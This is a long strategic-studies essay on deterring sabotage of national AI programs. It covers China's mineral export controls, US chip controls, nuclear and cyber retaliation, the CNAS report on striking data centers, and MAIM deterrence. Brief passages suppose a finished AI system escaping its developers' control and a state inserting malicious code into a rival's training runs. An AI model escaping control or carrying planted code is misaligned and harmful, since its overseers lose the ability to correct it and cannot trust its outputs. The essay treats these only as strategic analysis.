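### Tariffs and the first rare earth controls

China's current controls on rare earths began in a dispute over tariffs rather than chips. Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the powerful permanent magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025, after Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world, China began requiring export licenses for seven of them and for related magnets. At one stage, tariffs were heading toward 150%, according to Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended*.

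These controls stopped at least one American factory, Ford's Explorer plant in Chicago, which had to close because it had run out of magnets, according to Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*, a Romanian summary of a BBC report. Ford's chief executive said the company was living from hand to mouth. The clearest evidence that mineral controls hurt therefore comes from China's reply to tariffs, although China could impose the same controls in reply to chip restrictions.

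### The rules of October 2025

On 29 September 2025, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company in which they own at least a half stake. The "affiliates rule" was meant to stop Chinese firms from buying chipmaking equipment and other restricted technology through subsidiaries. About 1,100 Chinese entities were on the main blacklist, and one analysis projected that the rule would reach thousands of subsidiaries worldwide, according to *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*, a Reuters report in The Sun Malaysia.

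Ten days later, China announced its broadest controls yet. The most ambitious rule, reproduced in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), would require foreign companies to get China's permission to export certain products from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. For example, a motor part worth $1,000 would need a permit if it contained $1 worth of the listed metals. The rule covered magnets and also sputtering targets, which are blocks of material that chipmakers use to deposit very thin films.

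The ministry would generally refuse permits for military uses. It would decide case by case on products for making advanced logic chips (14 nanometers or smaller) or memory chips with at least 256 layers, and for AI research with possible military uses. This would have allowed China to slow supplies to the factories that make chips for American AI developers. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, noted that these technical limits were almost identical to those in American chip controls. China also took its claim to regulate goods made abroad from American practice. CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025) describes this as China's first use of the method.

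The affiliates rule is the most likely trigger for China's October controls. Cui (2025), in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, begins his account with it. China had other grievances too. The United States had imposed port fees on ships linked to China, and a congressional committee had just called for tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China's New Rare-Earth Controls Send Shockwaves Through Global Supply Chains*. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet within weeks, and CSIS thought the controls strengthened China's position in the talks. China probably issued the controls in reply to both chip restrictions and tariffs, with the meeting in mind.

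Trump responded by threatening a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. The controls on goods made abroad, the most far-reaching part of China's threat, were due to start on 1 December 2025, but the two presidents agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China therefore got a truce without enforcing those controls. The shortages earlier that year had presumably made the threat easier to believe.

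### What the truce suspended

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the terms. China suspended the October controls and agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. China also promised general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, a step the White House called the "de facto removal" of every control imposed since 2023.

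China paused its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but this only returned those exports to the ordinary licensing system, as Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains. The licensing requirement China imposed on seven rare earths in April 2025 also stayed in force. China could therefore still slow shipments without announcing new controls.

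Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027, and that the suspension of the affiliates rule is supposed to continue until then. In November, China extended its pause on the minerals ban to 27 January. The day after China announced this, the United States said it planned a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

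| Chinese measure | Main American action before it | Position on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023: controls on gallium and germanium | Chip controls of October 2022 | In force |
| December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Chip and equipment controls, one day earlier | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024: ban on dual-use goods for American military users | Same | In force |
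| April 2025: licenses for seven rare earths | Tariffs | In force |
| October 2025: wider rare earth rules | Affiliates rule, ten days earlier, during a tariff dispute | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

### Why a small trade can stop a large one

Rare earths are fairly common, but extracting a small amount usually means digging up a lot of rock. China does about 69% of the mining, more than 90% of the processing and, by the International Energy Agency's count, 94% of permanent magnet production. No other country has the plants and experience to process rare earths and make the magnets as cheaply.

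China's share of the other minerals varies. For 2025, the US Geological Survey put China at 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of natural graphite, but only 36% of mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Buyers therefore have more alternatives to China for antimony than for gallium, almost none of which is produced elsewhere.

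The materials China restricts cost little compared with the products that need them. Suppose a $40,000 car contains $200 worth of magnets. If China withholds the magnets, its exporters lose $200 in sales and the carmaker can't deliver the car. The carmaker loses less than the full price, since it saves on other parts and may deliver the car later, but it still loses many times what the exporters do. China can therefore sustain these controls for longer than it could a general trade embargo.

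American weapons makers are also exposed to China's export controls. *Pentagon to restrict Chinese minerals for weapons*, a UA.News summary of a South China Morning Post report, cites a study that found more than 28,000 components containing antimony, gallium, germanium or tungsten in nearly 1,400 American weapons systems. The researchers said Chinese restrictions were already delaying parts deliveries. Yttrium oxide from outside China cost 60% more than the overall price. An industry association warned that approving new sources could take up to two years.

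The time a buyer needs to find a substitute largely determines how much a cutoff hurts. Suppose a manufacturer needs 24 months to approve a new supplier and has three months of stock. If China stops exports without warning, the manufacturer goes without for 21 months. But if it began looking when the truce took effect in November 2025, it will have only 10 months of the approval process left by 10 January 2027. If it has also increased its stock to six months, a cutoff on that date would leave it without supplies for four months.

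This assumes that new suppliers can produce enough for everyone, which they couldn't at the start of the truce. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2025 that no Western project was likely to reach large scale within a year. Finding a new supplier is slow even for ordinary goods. American firms that moved away from China during the 2018–2019 trade conflict took three years on average to find a new supplier elsewhere in Asia, according to research cited in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026).

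Buyers also have a reason to return to cheaper Chinese supplies whenever relations improve. Mint expects many to keep their alternatives because the next dispute may be only months away. Weapons makers will have less choice because the Pentagon will tighten its limits on Chinese magnets, tungsten and tantalum in January 2027. It is also putting about $174 million into an Australian gallium plant. In late November 2026, several American agencies warned that China was trying to stop companies from diversifying, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026).

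### Whether American chip policy changed

China won one concession on chips when the United States suspended the affiliates rule, which was partly meant to keep chipmaking equipment from blacklisted firms. In exchange, China suspended its rare earth controls. In the Straits Times report on the minerals ban, Bloomberg says China's controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

The main chip controls stayed in place, however. The White House's list of American commitments contains nothing about AI chips. After the truce, Trump said Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips would still not go to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). The United States licensed sales of the less advanced H200, but it had already begun to loosen its controls on AI chips before China announced the October rules. The April rare earth controls could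 have contributed to that earlier loosening, but so could lobbying by Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the industry's most prominent opponent of the chip controls.

The strongest evidence against a lasting effect came on November 16, 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule that Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes as the Trump administration's most significant effort to regulate AI exports. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips abroad, and the rule is meant to stop this. Suppliers need a license to send such chips to a data center anywhere that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, less than 1% of the computing power at the Ulanqab site in China. The rule also requires licenses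 for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

The department released the rule days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, with the minerals truce due to expire in less than two months. This was an especially risky time to issue new chip controls, so China's leverage was apparently not enough to prevent them. China threatened countermeasures the next day, in a statement published in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, China extended its pause on the minerals ban.

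On 30 November, China announced that it would require export licenses for some humanoid robots. Chinese companies made 97% of humanoid robot shipments in the first three quarters of 2026. Bloomberg linked the requirement to restrictions the United States placed on foreign robots in July, so it may have had little to do with chips. China could still respond to the November rule by restricting mineral exports when the pauses expire in January.

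Fear of losing minerals might have delayed the November rule, which lawyers had long expected. But Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier that month, and the Chinese government had been expecting tougher controls ever since, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. He got the job back with Trump's help a week after the rule came out, so the timing may owe more to American politics than to minerals. China's controls seem to have won the suspension of one rule and some tariff relief, but they have not led the United States to let China buy the best chips.

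### Leverage that sabotage cannot remove

China's ability to retaliate with mineral export controls would easily survive an attack on its AI program, because neither chip restrictions nor the destruction of a data center would affect its mines or refineries. Bombing the refineries wouldn't help the attacker, because it would cut off the same minerals that China was threatening to withhold.

An attacker can't take away China's leverage over minerals, but it can weaken over time as other countries build refineries and China's share of refining falls. Iran's leverage over the Strait of Hormuz is more lasting because it depends on geography. Each time China uses the controls, it gives other countries another reason to build. Caixin's *China's Latest Rare Earth Clampdown Will Hit Foreign Defense, Chip Firms Hard* (2025) cites analysts who said the October 2025 rules would push the United States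 to become self-sufficient faster. If it succeeds, China will still have its mines and refineries but will be much less able to punish anyone with them.

The threat to restrict mineral exports is believable because China has carried out smaller versions of it several times. To deter an attack, the harm from retaliation needs to be only a little over 1.1 times the attacker's gain if retaliation is 90% likely, compared with ten times if it is 10% likely. Economic retaliation can therefore deter with far less damage than a nuclear threat that nobody expects a government to carry out.

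Even so, the damage may not be enough to deter sabotage. The United States acted as if it valued access to minerals more than the affiliates rule but less than its main chip controls. A government that believed its rival was about to gain permanent dominance would care much more about stopping it, and would probably accept closed car factories to do so. Retaliation also exposes China to replies such as Trump's threatened software ban.

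China's rare earth licensing applies to every country, so a dispute with the United States also causes trouble for Europe and Japan. This can work to China's advantage. In October 2026, China asked European governments to help resolve license cases involving Chinese firms while offering to keep easing rare earth exports to Europe, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). But the licensing also encourages the affected countries to develop new sources together. When the leaders of the United States, India, Australia and Japan met in November 2026, Trump promoted deals that would reduce their dependence on a single supplier.

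China's mineral controls do best on the third function, patience. China took ten months to answer the 2022 chip controls with mineral controls and one day to answer those of December 2024, and nothing about the mineral controls forced it to hurry either time. It can tighten licensing, suspend it for two months and tighten it again. The leverage weakens over years, not days, so China has little reason to use it before establishing what happened.

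China could also use mineral controls to respond to an attack that it suspected but couldn't prove. The December 2024 notice contained no accusation, and a ban after an unexplained data center fire could use the same wording. The saboteur would probably understand that the ban was retaliation, but other governments might see only another trade dispute, which would make the ban less useful as a warning to them.

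Mineral export controls would work too slowly in a close race, such as one in which a rival was two months from superintelligence. Manufacturers feel a shortage only once their stocks run out, and their governments may take months longer to make concessions.

### What the United States and its allies can withhold

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have a similar hold over chipmaking equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and American and Japanese companies supply other essential tools. In October 2023, the United States extended its export controls to equipment for making some chips below 16 nanometers, apparently to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions. The American rules also limit what American citizens and companies can do for Chinese chip factories.

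Control over chipmaking machines should provide leverage for longer than China's control over minerals. Building a gallium refinery mostly takes money and time, but no competitor has yet been able to copy the best machines. Restricting them also affects AI directly, because without better machines China will struggle to make enough advanced chips to replace any it loses.

Withholding chipmaking machines works more slowly than withholding minerals. A factory uses up its gallium and needs more, whereas a chipmaking machine keeps running for years if its owner can maintain it. Withholding new machines therefore mostly prevents a chipmaker from expanding or moving to more advanced chips. It also requires agreement among three governments with different commercial interests, while China's Ministry of Commerce can stop mineral exports with a one-page notice.

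More importantly, the United States has already used much of this leverage. A threat deters only if the other side still has something to lose, and China has already lost access to the best chips and machines without sabotaging anyone. The November 2026 rule also cuts off rented computing power. To punish an attack on a data center, American officials could still stop sales of software and any equipment they still allowed. They could also offer to lift existing controls if China refrained from such attacks, but they would then give up the restrictions they rely on to slow its AI program.

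## Threats to answer sabotage of AI facilities with military force

Missiles work in minutes, while trade restrictions take months to hurt, and the United States has already imposed most of those that would hurt China's AI program. A major power that loses a data center to sabotage still has its air force, its navy and any nuclear weapons, so it has many ways to hurt the saboteur. The saboteur has to guess whether the victim would use them. Official declarations are some guide, but how governments responded to past cyberattacks is a better one.

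### What governments have declared

The most explicit American threat is in the Pentagon's February 2018 statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review. Like the 2010 review before it, it limited nuclear use to "extreme circumstances". NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear risks, points out that two new sentences greatly changed what counted as extreme. They added "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, or the command and warning systems of those forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* took this to cover a crippling cyberattack or one that badly damaged the power grid.

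Officials played down the change. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the Pentagon was restating its existing policy. Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defense secretary, called the wording a stabilizing clarification, according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018). But the Pentagon didn't specify how much damage would be enough to prompt a nuclear response, so an enemy still had to guess. The Biden administration's 2022 review dropped the two sentences and kept a vaguer warning that nuclear weapons also help deter a narrow range of other attacks with strategic consequences.

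Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows it to use nuclear weapons if an enemy disables critical state or military facilities and so disrupts Russia's ability to retaliate, or if a conventional attack critically threatens its sovereignty or territory. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Its 2019 defense white paper repeated the promise and warned generally that China would counterattack if attacked. Taken literally, the promise rules out a nuclear reply to the bombing of a data center but allows any non-nuclear military reply.

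None of these documents names AI facilities. A large data center might count as infrastructure under the 2018 wording, but a connection to nuclear forces would matter far more in both American and Russian policy. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, says American nuclear command has more than 250 systems. The general in charge of American nuclear forces told the Senate in 2025 that AI would help them follow events and respond in time. If any of that work depended on a commercial site, a saboteur could disrupt nuclear command without knowing it.

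Delaney argues that a vague threat can still deter. NATO countries have no published rule for when they will shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if it expected no response. However, the comparison makes nuclear threats look more credible than they are. Air forces routinely intercept intruders, and Turkey shot down a Russian jet in 2015, but no country has ever used a nuclear weapon in reply to a cyberattack.

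### What governments have done after cyberattacks

Less than two weeks after the Pentagon released the 2018 review, the White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, malicious software that had spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017. It called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. A former White House official later put the damage at more than $10 billion. The United States responded with sanctions and, in 2020, criminal charges against six Russian officers. Much of the damage outside Ukraine may have been unintended, which would have made a military response harder to justify. Still, the case suggests that a cyberattack can do great damage without drawing a military response.

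In July 2022, a cyberattack shut down many of the Albanian government's online services. Albania blamed Iran, and in September it broke off diplomatic relations and gave Iranian diplomats 24 hours to leave. Prime Minister Edi Rama said he had considered asking NATO to treat the attack as an attack on every member, but decided against it. Albania's public response did not prevent another cyberattack, which hit the computers of its border police within days of the break.

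The best-known military response to a cyberattack came on 5 May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed a Hamas cyber unit. The Israeli military said the unit had just tried to attack Israeli targets online. But Israel had already blocked that attack, and the two sides were in their second day of heavy fighting, with hundreds of rockets fired from Gaza and hundreds of Israeli strikes. Hamas also had no nuclear weapons. The raid shows that a government may bomb hackers during a battle, but it is poor evidence that a cyberattack would start a war between nuclear powers.

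Past responses to cyberattacks may look mild partly because the attacks were mild. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that governments have almost always used cyber weapons for tactical purposes, because attackers struggle to predict the effects and to gather enough experts for a large operation. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that no cyberattack has disabled a whole society, even in the war in Ukraine. A government might respond much more forcefully to losing a program it thought would decide its country's future.

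### Why replies in another domain are hard to get right

The political scientists Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke edited the main academic book on these replies, *Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2019). They argue that each military instrument is good for some political purposes and bad for others. Troops stationed in an ally's territory make a promise to defend it believable, because they will be in the fighting from the start. Ships can go almost anywhere, but that mobility also makes them easy to withdraw. Cyber weapons depend on secrecy, so a government that demonstrates one to make a threat also shows its enemy which flaw to repair.

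This makes cyber weapons useful for sabotage but awkward for deterring it. Missiles suit deterrence better than sabotage. Everyone knows that the United States and China have them and what they can do, so neither country has to reveal a secret to make a threat. The saboteur's doubts will be about whether the victim is willing to fire.

One reason to doubt these threats is that nobody has agreed on what military response would be proportionate to a ruined training run. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance drone, Donald Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, saying that they would have killed about 150 people and would not have been proportionate. The United States reportedly launched cyberattacks on Iranian military computers instead. By that standard, a government would find it hard to justify killing many people in response to sabotage that disabled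 a data center but injured no one.

In survey experiments that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with the same effects. A president in a real crisis might think differently, but would have to take the public's reluctance into account.

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2017) describes a more dangerous problem caused by secrecy. Suppose one state has secretly gained the ability to disable another's nuclear command system. It can't reveal this, because the other state would fix the flaw. In a crisis, the other state stands firm because it wrongly believes it can still retaliate, while the intruder takes risks because it feels safe. In the large war game on nuclear command systems discussed earlier, players with access to the enemy's networks showed the same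 overconfidence.

An intruder in a cloud company's network might want to spoil a training run, map the armed forces' software, or both. The victim may see only the intrusion and assume the most hostile motive. Delaney similarly argues that AI infrastructure in general is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it could look more aggressive than the attacker intended.

### What nuclear weapons add to a smaller threat

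It is very hard to believe that a state would deliberately launch a nuclear attack over a lost data center, but nuclear weapons can still make a saboteur cautious. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker gains 10 units from sabotage, which it keeps whatever happens next, and would lose 10,000 in a nuclear war. Its expected loss then exceeds its gain if the sabotage raises the chance of nuclear war by more than 0.1 percentage points.

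| Reply | Chance that the victim makes it | Harm to the attacker | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 90% | 3 | 2.7 |
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Missile strike on a data center, with no risk of a wider war | 30% | 20 | 6 |
| The same strike, with a 1% risk that it leads to nuclear war | 30% | 20 + 1% of 10,000 = 120 | 36 |

Only the last reply has an expected harm greater than the gain. The attacker need only believe that a limited exchange of missiles could get out of control, not that anyone would choose to start a nuclear war over a data center. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of danger "the threat that leaves something to chance". With these figures, the threat deters even if the chance of a missile strike is as low as 9%.

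The victim would run the same risk. If it would also lose 10,000 in a nuclear war, ordering the strike carries an expected loss of at least 100, ten times what the attacker gained. A government that reasons this way will probably choose sanctions. It might order the strike anyway out of anger, to protect its reputation, or because the two countries were already at war.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, said that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of weapons than on which side cares more and will run greater risks. In an AI race, this may favor the saboteur, because sabotaging a training run delays the leader, while the follower may expect to lose its independence if it lets the run finish. The leader's threats become more convincing if it also thinks its survival is at stake, perhaps because the follower is close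 behind and would use a lead against it.

### Stokes on sabotage and bombing

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and works through the choices the United States and China would face, including what the United States might do if China were about to win the race to build it.

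Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as suggesting that the lagging state could sabotage the leading state's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thought that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to Dir.bg's Bulgarian news report *Съветник на Обама*, his reason was that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as below the level of war.

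Stokes's last and most dangerous option was bombing. He noted that conventional weapons could destroy a data center but warned, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, that this would cross a major threshold. Dir.bg's fuller account adds that the United States and China have never crossed such a threshold in their relations.

In its summary, CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, which is more cautious than the call for air strikes that news headlines suggested. Stokes also doubts that AGI would bring dominance automatically, since a government would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. A state that accepted this would have less reason to risk a war by bombing its rival.

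According to Dir.bg, Stokes doesn't work out how China would probably respond to bombing. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, pointed out that both countries are nuclear powers and said the meaning of such strikes needed no elaboration. This hint at a nuclear response is hard to reconcile with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The commentary isn't official policy, but it shows how a threat can circulate without the government making it.

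Stokes's distinction between cyberattacks and bombing is consistent with past conduct and with the survey experiments. The distinction would be less useful if a cyberattack started a fire that killed data center staff, because the victim would then be responding to deaths as well as lost files. His reasoning also applies if the United States is the victim. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the current American lead at about seven months, so for now China has the stronger motive for sabotage, and the United States would have to decide how to respond.

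### Where fear enters Delaney's estimate

Delaney's estimates, described earlier, apply to that situation. Delaney estimated a 70% chance that China would fear losing nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%.

Fear of escalation affects the second and third estimates in opposite ways. China's fear of retaliation protects the American program, and Delaney thinks this fear would be strongest if the United States had publicly committed to a firm response. America's fear of a world war makes the program more vulnerable, because it makes backing down more attractive. Delaney expects the American public to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning permanent dominance.

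The next table keeps his 70% and varies the other two figures. Only the first row contains his own estimates.

| Situation | China sabotages | United States backs down | Sabotage threats hold back American AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimates | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| The United States makes a convincing threat to retaliate | 30% | 30% | 6% |
| China offers to limit its own program too | 60% | 80% | 34% |
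| The two countries are already at war over Taiwan | 80% | 30% | 17% |

A convincing American threat has a large effect because it reduces both figures. The third row reflects Delaney's view that the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American AI while racing ahead with its own, and would be more willing to negotiate if China held back as well. The last row is the most worrying because sabotage would be more common and less effective. Delaney notes that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once the countries were fighting over Taiwan, but the United States might then be less willing to give way.

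Delaney also warns that the United States might not believe a Chinese threat, since China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little. China might have to carry out some sabotage to be taken seriously, and each step would test how much the United States would tolerate.

Delaney's six-month requirement would also be hard for a saboteur to meet. Destroying the largest American site with missiles would be an act of war, yet it might delay the interrupted model by only two months. He suggests that China could instead insert malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim that it had, and leave the United States unable to trust its models for sensitive work. If the developer had to retrain from the beginning, the delay could reach about six months.

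Military threats therefore protect an AI program best against the most visible attacks. They probably deter China from firing missiles at a data center in the United States, but they do much less to deter tampering, which the victim might not discover for months and could struggle to trace.

### Whether advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power

Even if a state would never use its nuclear weapons to retaliate for the sabotage of a data center, those weapons can protect the state while it rebuilds. A rival with better AI still can't safely invade a country that could destroy the rival's cities. This protection lasts only as long as the nuclear forces remain secure.

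Nikita Lalwani, also of Carnegie, told Rodriguez that a state could defeat a second strike by destroying all the enemy's weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or shooting down surviving missiles. AI Frontiers argues that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. According to LawAI, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that such systems would find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. LawAI is unsure, since arsenals might prove quite resistant.

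Pimpale makes a more detailed case that relies mostly on known technologies. AI would make satellites, interceptors and military research much cheaper, and the most practical attack would then be a surprise one in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their mobile missile launchers in garrisons, so an attacker would have only a few submarines to find. Some weapons could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a reply.

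Missile defense would deal with whatever survived, and Pimpale considers it essential to the plan. He gives the United States 44 interceptors today, each with a 55% chance of success. Suppose that a country has 600 nuclear warheads, a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, and it launches the remaining 30. If interceptors succeed or fail independently and nobody uses decoys:

- with 44 interceptors, about 10 of the 30 warheads get through
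- with 150 interceptors, or five for each warhead, the chance that at least one gets through is about 43%
- with 300 interceptors, or ten for each warhead, that chance falls to about 1%

Pimpale expects AI to make thousands of ground-based interceptors affordable, along with about 100,000 in space. That would be more than enough against 30 warheads, but Winter-Levy points out that a single submarine may carry as many as 200. The attacker would then need 2,000 interceptors to keep the ratio at ten to one. As with the defender's launchers, the arithmetic also depends on the interceptors succeeding or failing independently. If one kind of decoy worked against all of them, the whole defense could fail at once.

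Submarines are the strongest reason to doubt that a country could use AI to disarm a nuclear rival. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that seawater blocks nearly all signals that work in air, that submarines make very little noise, and that an attacker would have to find all of them at once. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors, but the defender could use decoys, recorded submarine sounds and jamming. Mobile launchers can hide under netting or in tunnels. Many of these countermeasures are cheap, so a country that is behind in AI can still use them.

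As Fearon pointed out, the attacker also can't rehearse. Lalwani doubts that a president would order a nuclear attack because an AI system reported the location of every Chinese weapon. Perry World House makes the same argument about AGI in general, which might identify the best available plan of attack, but carrying it out would still be a gamble. Cyberattacks on command networks may be a more plausible danger than finding every submarine, since they could delay a launch order without destroying any weapons, but they would be just as hard to test on the real target.

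The Modern War Institute takes a middle position. It expects AI to speed up the old contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them, though any advantage may be brief and hard to measure. That uncertainty could discourage a first strike, but it could also lead both sides to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

The skeptics have the better argument about the next few years, because the attacker needs nearly everything to work at once and the defender needs only a few survivors. Their case is weaker over the longer term. Pimpale's estimate assumes continued AI progress into the mid-2030s and enormous construction in space, and he assesses only whether the attack is technically possible. If AI greatly sped up both research and manufacturing, today's countermeasures might not be enough.

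### What a sabotaged state can afford to wait for

For a state whose AI program has just been disabled, the dispute is mainly about how long it can safely wait. If the skeptics are right, its nuclear forces give it patience, the third function of a second strike. It could spend months rebuilding and finding out who was responsible, and its rival still couldn't conquer it.

Pimpale's argument also suggests that a sabotaged country could wait a little before responding. He estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead before it could carry out a disarming attack. A month of attribution would take up only 2% to 4% of that time. But rebuilding could take 24 to 27 months in the worst case estimated earlier, and by then the two-year minimum would have passed.

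The victim would also need to notice what its rival was doing. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that a state couldn't easily hide underwater sensors across the oceans or a huge missile defense system, so other countries would have time to respond. But better AI for analyzing existing intelligence would be nearly invisible, and a rival might learn to track mobile launchers without building anything a satellite could photograph. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as a data center. Winter-Levy accepts that dangerous periods of vulnerability could open if AI advanced faster than governments adapted.

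A cautious victim can use the time to protect its nuclear forces instead of retaliating. It could send more submarines to sea, move its launchers out of their garrisons and add decoys. Pimpale agrees that a higher alert level makes a disarming attack much harder. These steps would restore some of the country's security without harming anyone, and they don't require proof of who committed the sabotage. But if a nuclear power disperses its missiles just after an unexplained fire at a data center, its rival may think the country is preparing for war.

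Some measures meant to let a government wait before retaliating would instead push it to act sooner. A government that fears losing its weapons may plan to launch them on warning, before an attack lands, or let machines make part of the decision. Modern War Institute notes that Russia has reportedly kept a partly automatic Soviet system for retaliating if the country's leaders are lost. North Korea stated in 2022 that an attack endangering its nuclear command would trigger an automatic nuclear strike. Such arrangements make retaliation more certain but leave less time to discover that an alarm was false.

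Russia may face this choice before China does. Delaney thinks Russia could have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it has little chance of competing. It also has much less to lose from sabotage in return. Its nuclear forces are therefore its best protection, both against being left behind and against retaliation if it attacks. The United States would have to take those forces into account before responding to Russian sabotage with military force.

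## Whether deterrence by denial is stable without a guaranteed reply

If MAIM needs no retaliation, as Hendrycks and Khoja claim, the weaknesses of trade controls, military threats and sabotage in kind matter much less. The threat to sabotage a bid for superintelligence would only have to convince the racing state that the bid will fail. The standoff would be stable, though, only if one government concluded that racing isn't worthwhile and the other was willing to sabotage a real bid for dominance but left ordinary AI programs alone.

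### How reliable the sabotage has to be

Let q be the chance that sabotage stops a project for good, V the value of success and K the remaining cost. By the same reasoning as before, a government that weighs only gains and costs will race if

(1 − q)V > K

With V = 100 and K = 10, racing pays unless q is at least 0.9.

That figure is hard to reach, because q is the probability that the rival's spies notice the project in time, its leaders order the attack, and the attack works. If each of these happens 90% of the time, q is only about 73%. For q to reach 90%, each would have to happen about 97% of the time.

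A racer that fears losing control of its own system is easier to deter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that loss of control would ruin both the leader and the follower. Suppose the racer sees a 20% chance that its finished system escapes control, an outcome it values at −100. Finishing the system is then worth only 60 on average, and sabotage has to work 83% of the time to deter the racer, instead of 90%.

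Caution about money and prestige could also strengthen deterrence. MIRI notes that a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter a government even when the average outcome favors racing. If q is 0.8, the racer has a one-in-five chance of a net gain of 90 and a four-in-five chance of losing 10, for an average gain of 10. A government that weighed losses two and a half times as heavily as gains would hold back.

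But leaders might also take risks they would normally avoid. MIRI suggests a government may let its companies press on because it fears any interference would make it lose the race. If holding back meant a rival would win, at a loss of 100, then success would be worth 200 more than failure, and sabotage would have to work 95% of the time to deter the government. Denial is therefore weakest against a government that thinks somebody is bound to build superintelligence.

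### Whether stopping costs as much as being stopped

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that a state loses its AI program either way. The strength of this objection depends on what the state keeps by complying. Suppose it would keep an ordinary AI industry worth 15, which successful sabotage would destroy. It then races only if (1 − q)V − K is greater than 15, so sabotage has to work 75% of the time to deter it. If complying leaves it with nothing, sabotage again has to work 90% of the time.

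MAIM's proponents want inspections to protect ordinary AI services. That would be a good answer to the objection if those services could be separated from dangerous projects, which MIRI doubts. Training a better programming model also improves the skills that AI systems need to do AI research, even if the company is not aiming for an intelligence recursion. A rule broad enough to cover the dangerous projects might therefore forbid much of the industry that is supposed to be the reward for complying.

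A second difficulty comes from the sabotage itself. The 75% figure is based on the assumption that sabotage would also destroy the racer's ordinary industry. Sabotage that spoiled only one training run would be much less likely to start a war, but the racer would keep its industry whether or not it complied, so it would have no extra reason to comply. A threat of broad sabotage best answers the objection, but it is also the threat a saboteur would be most reluctant to carry out.

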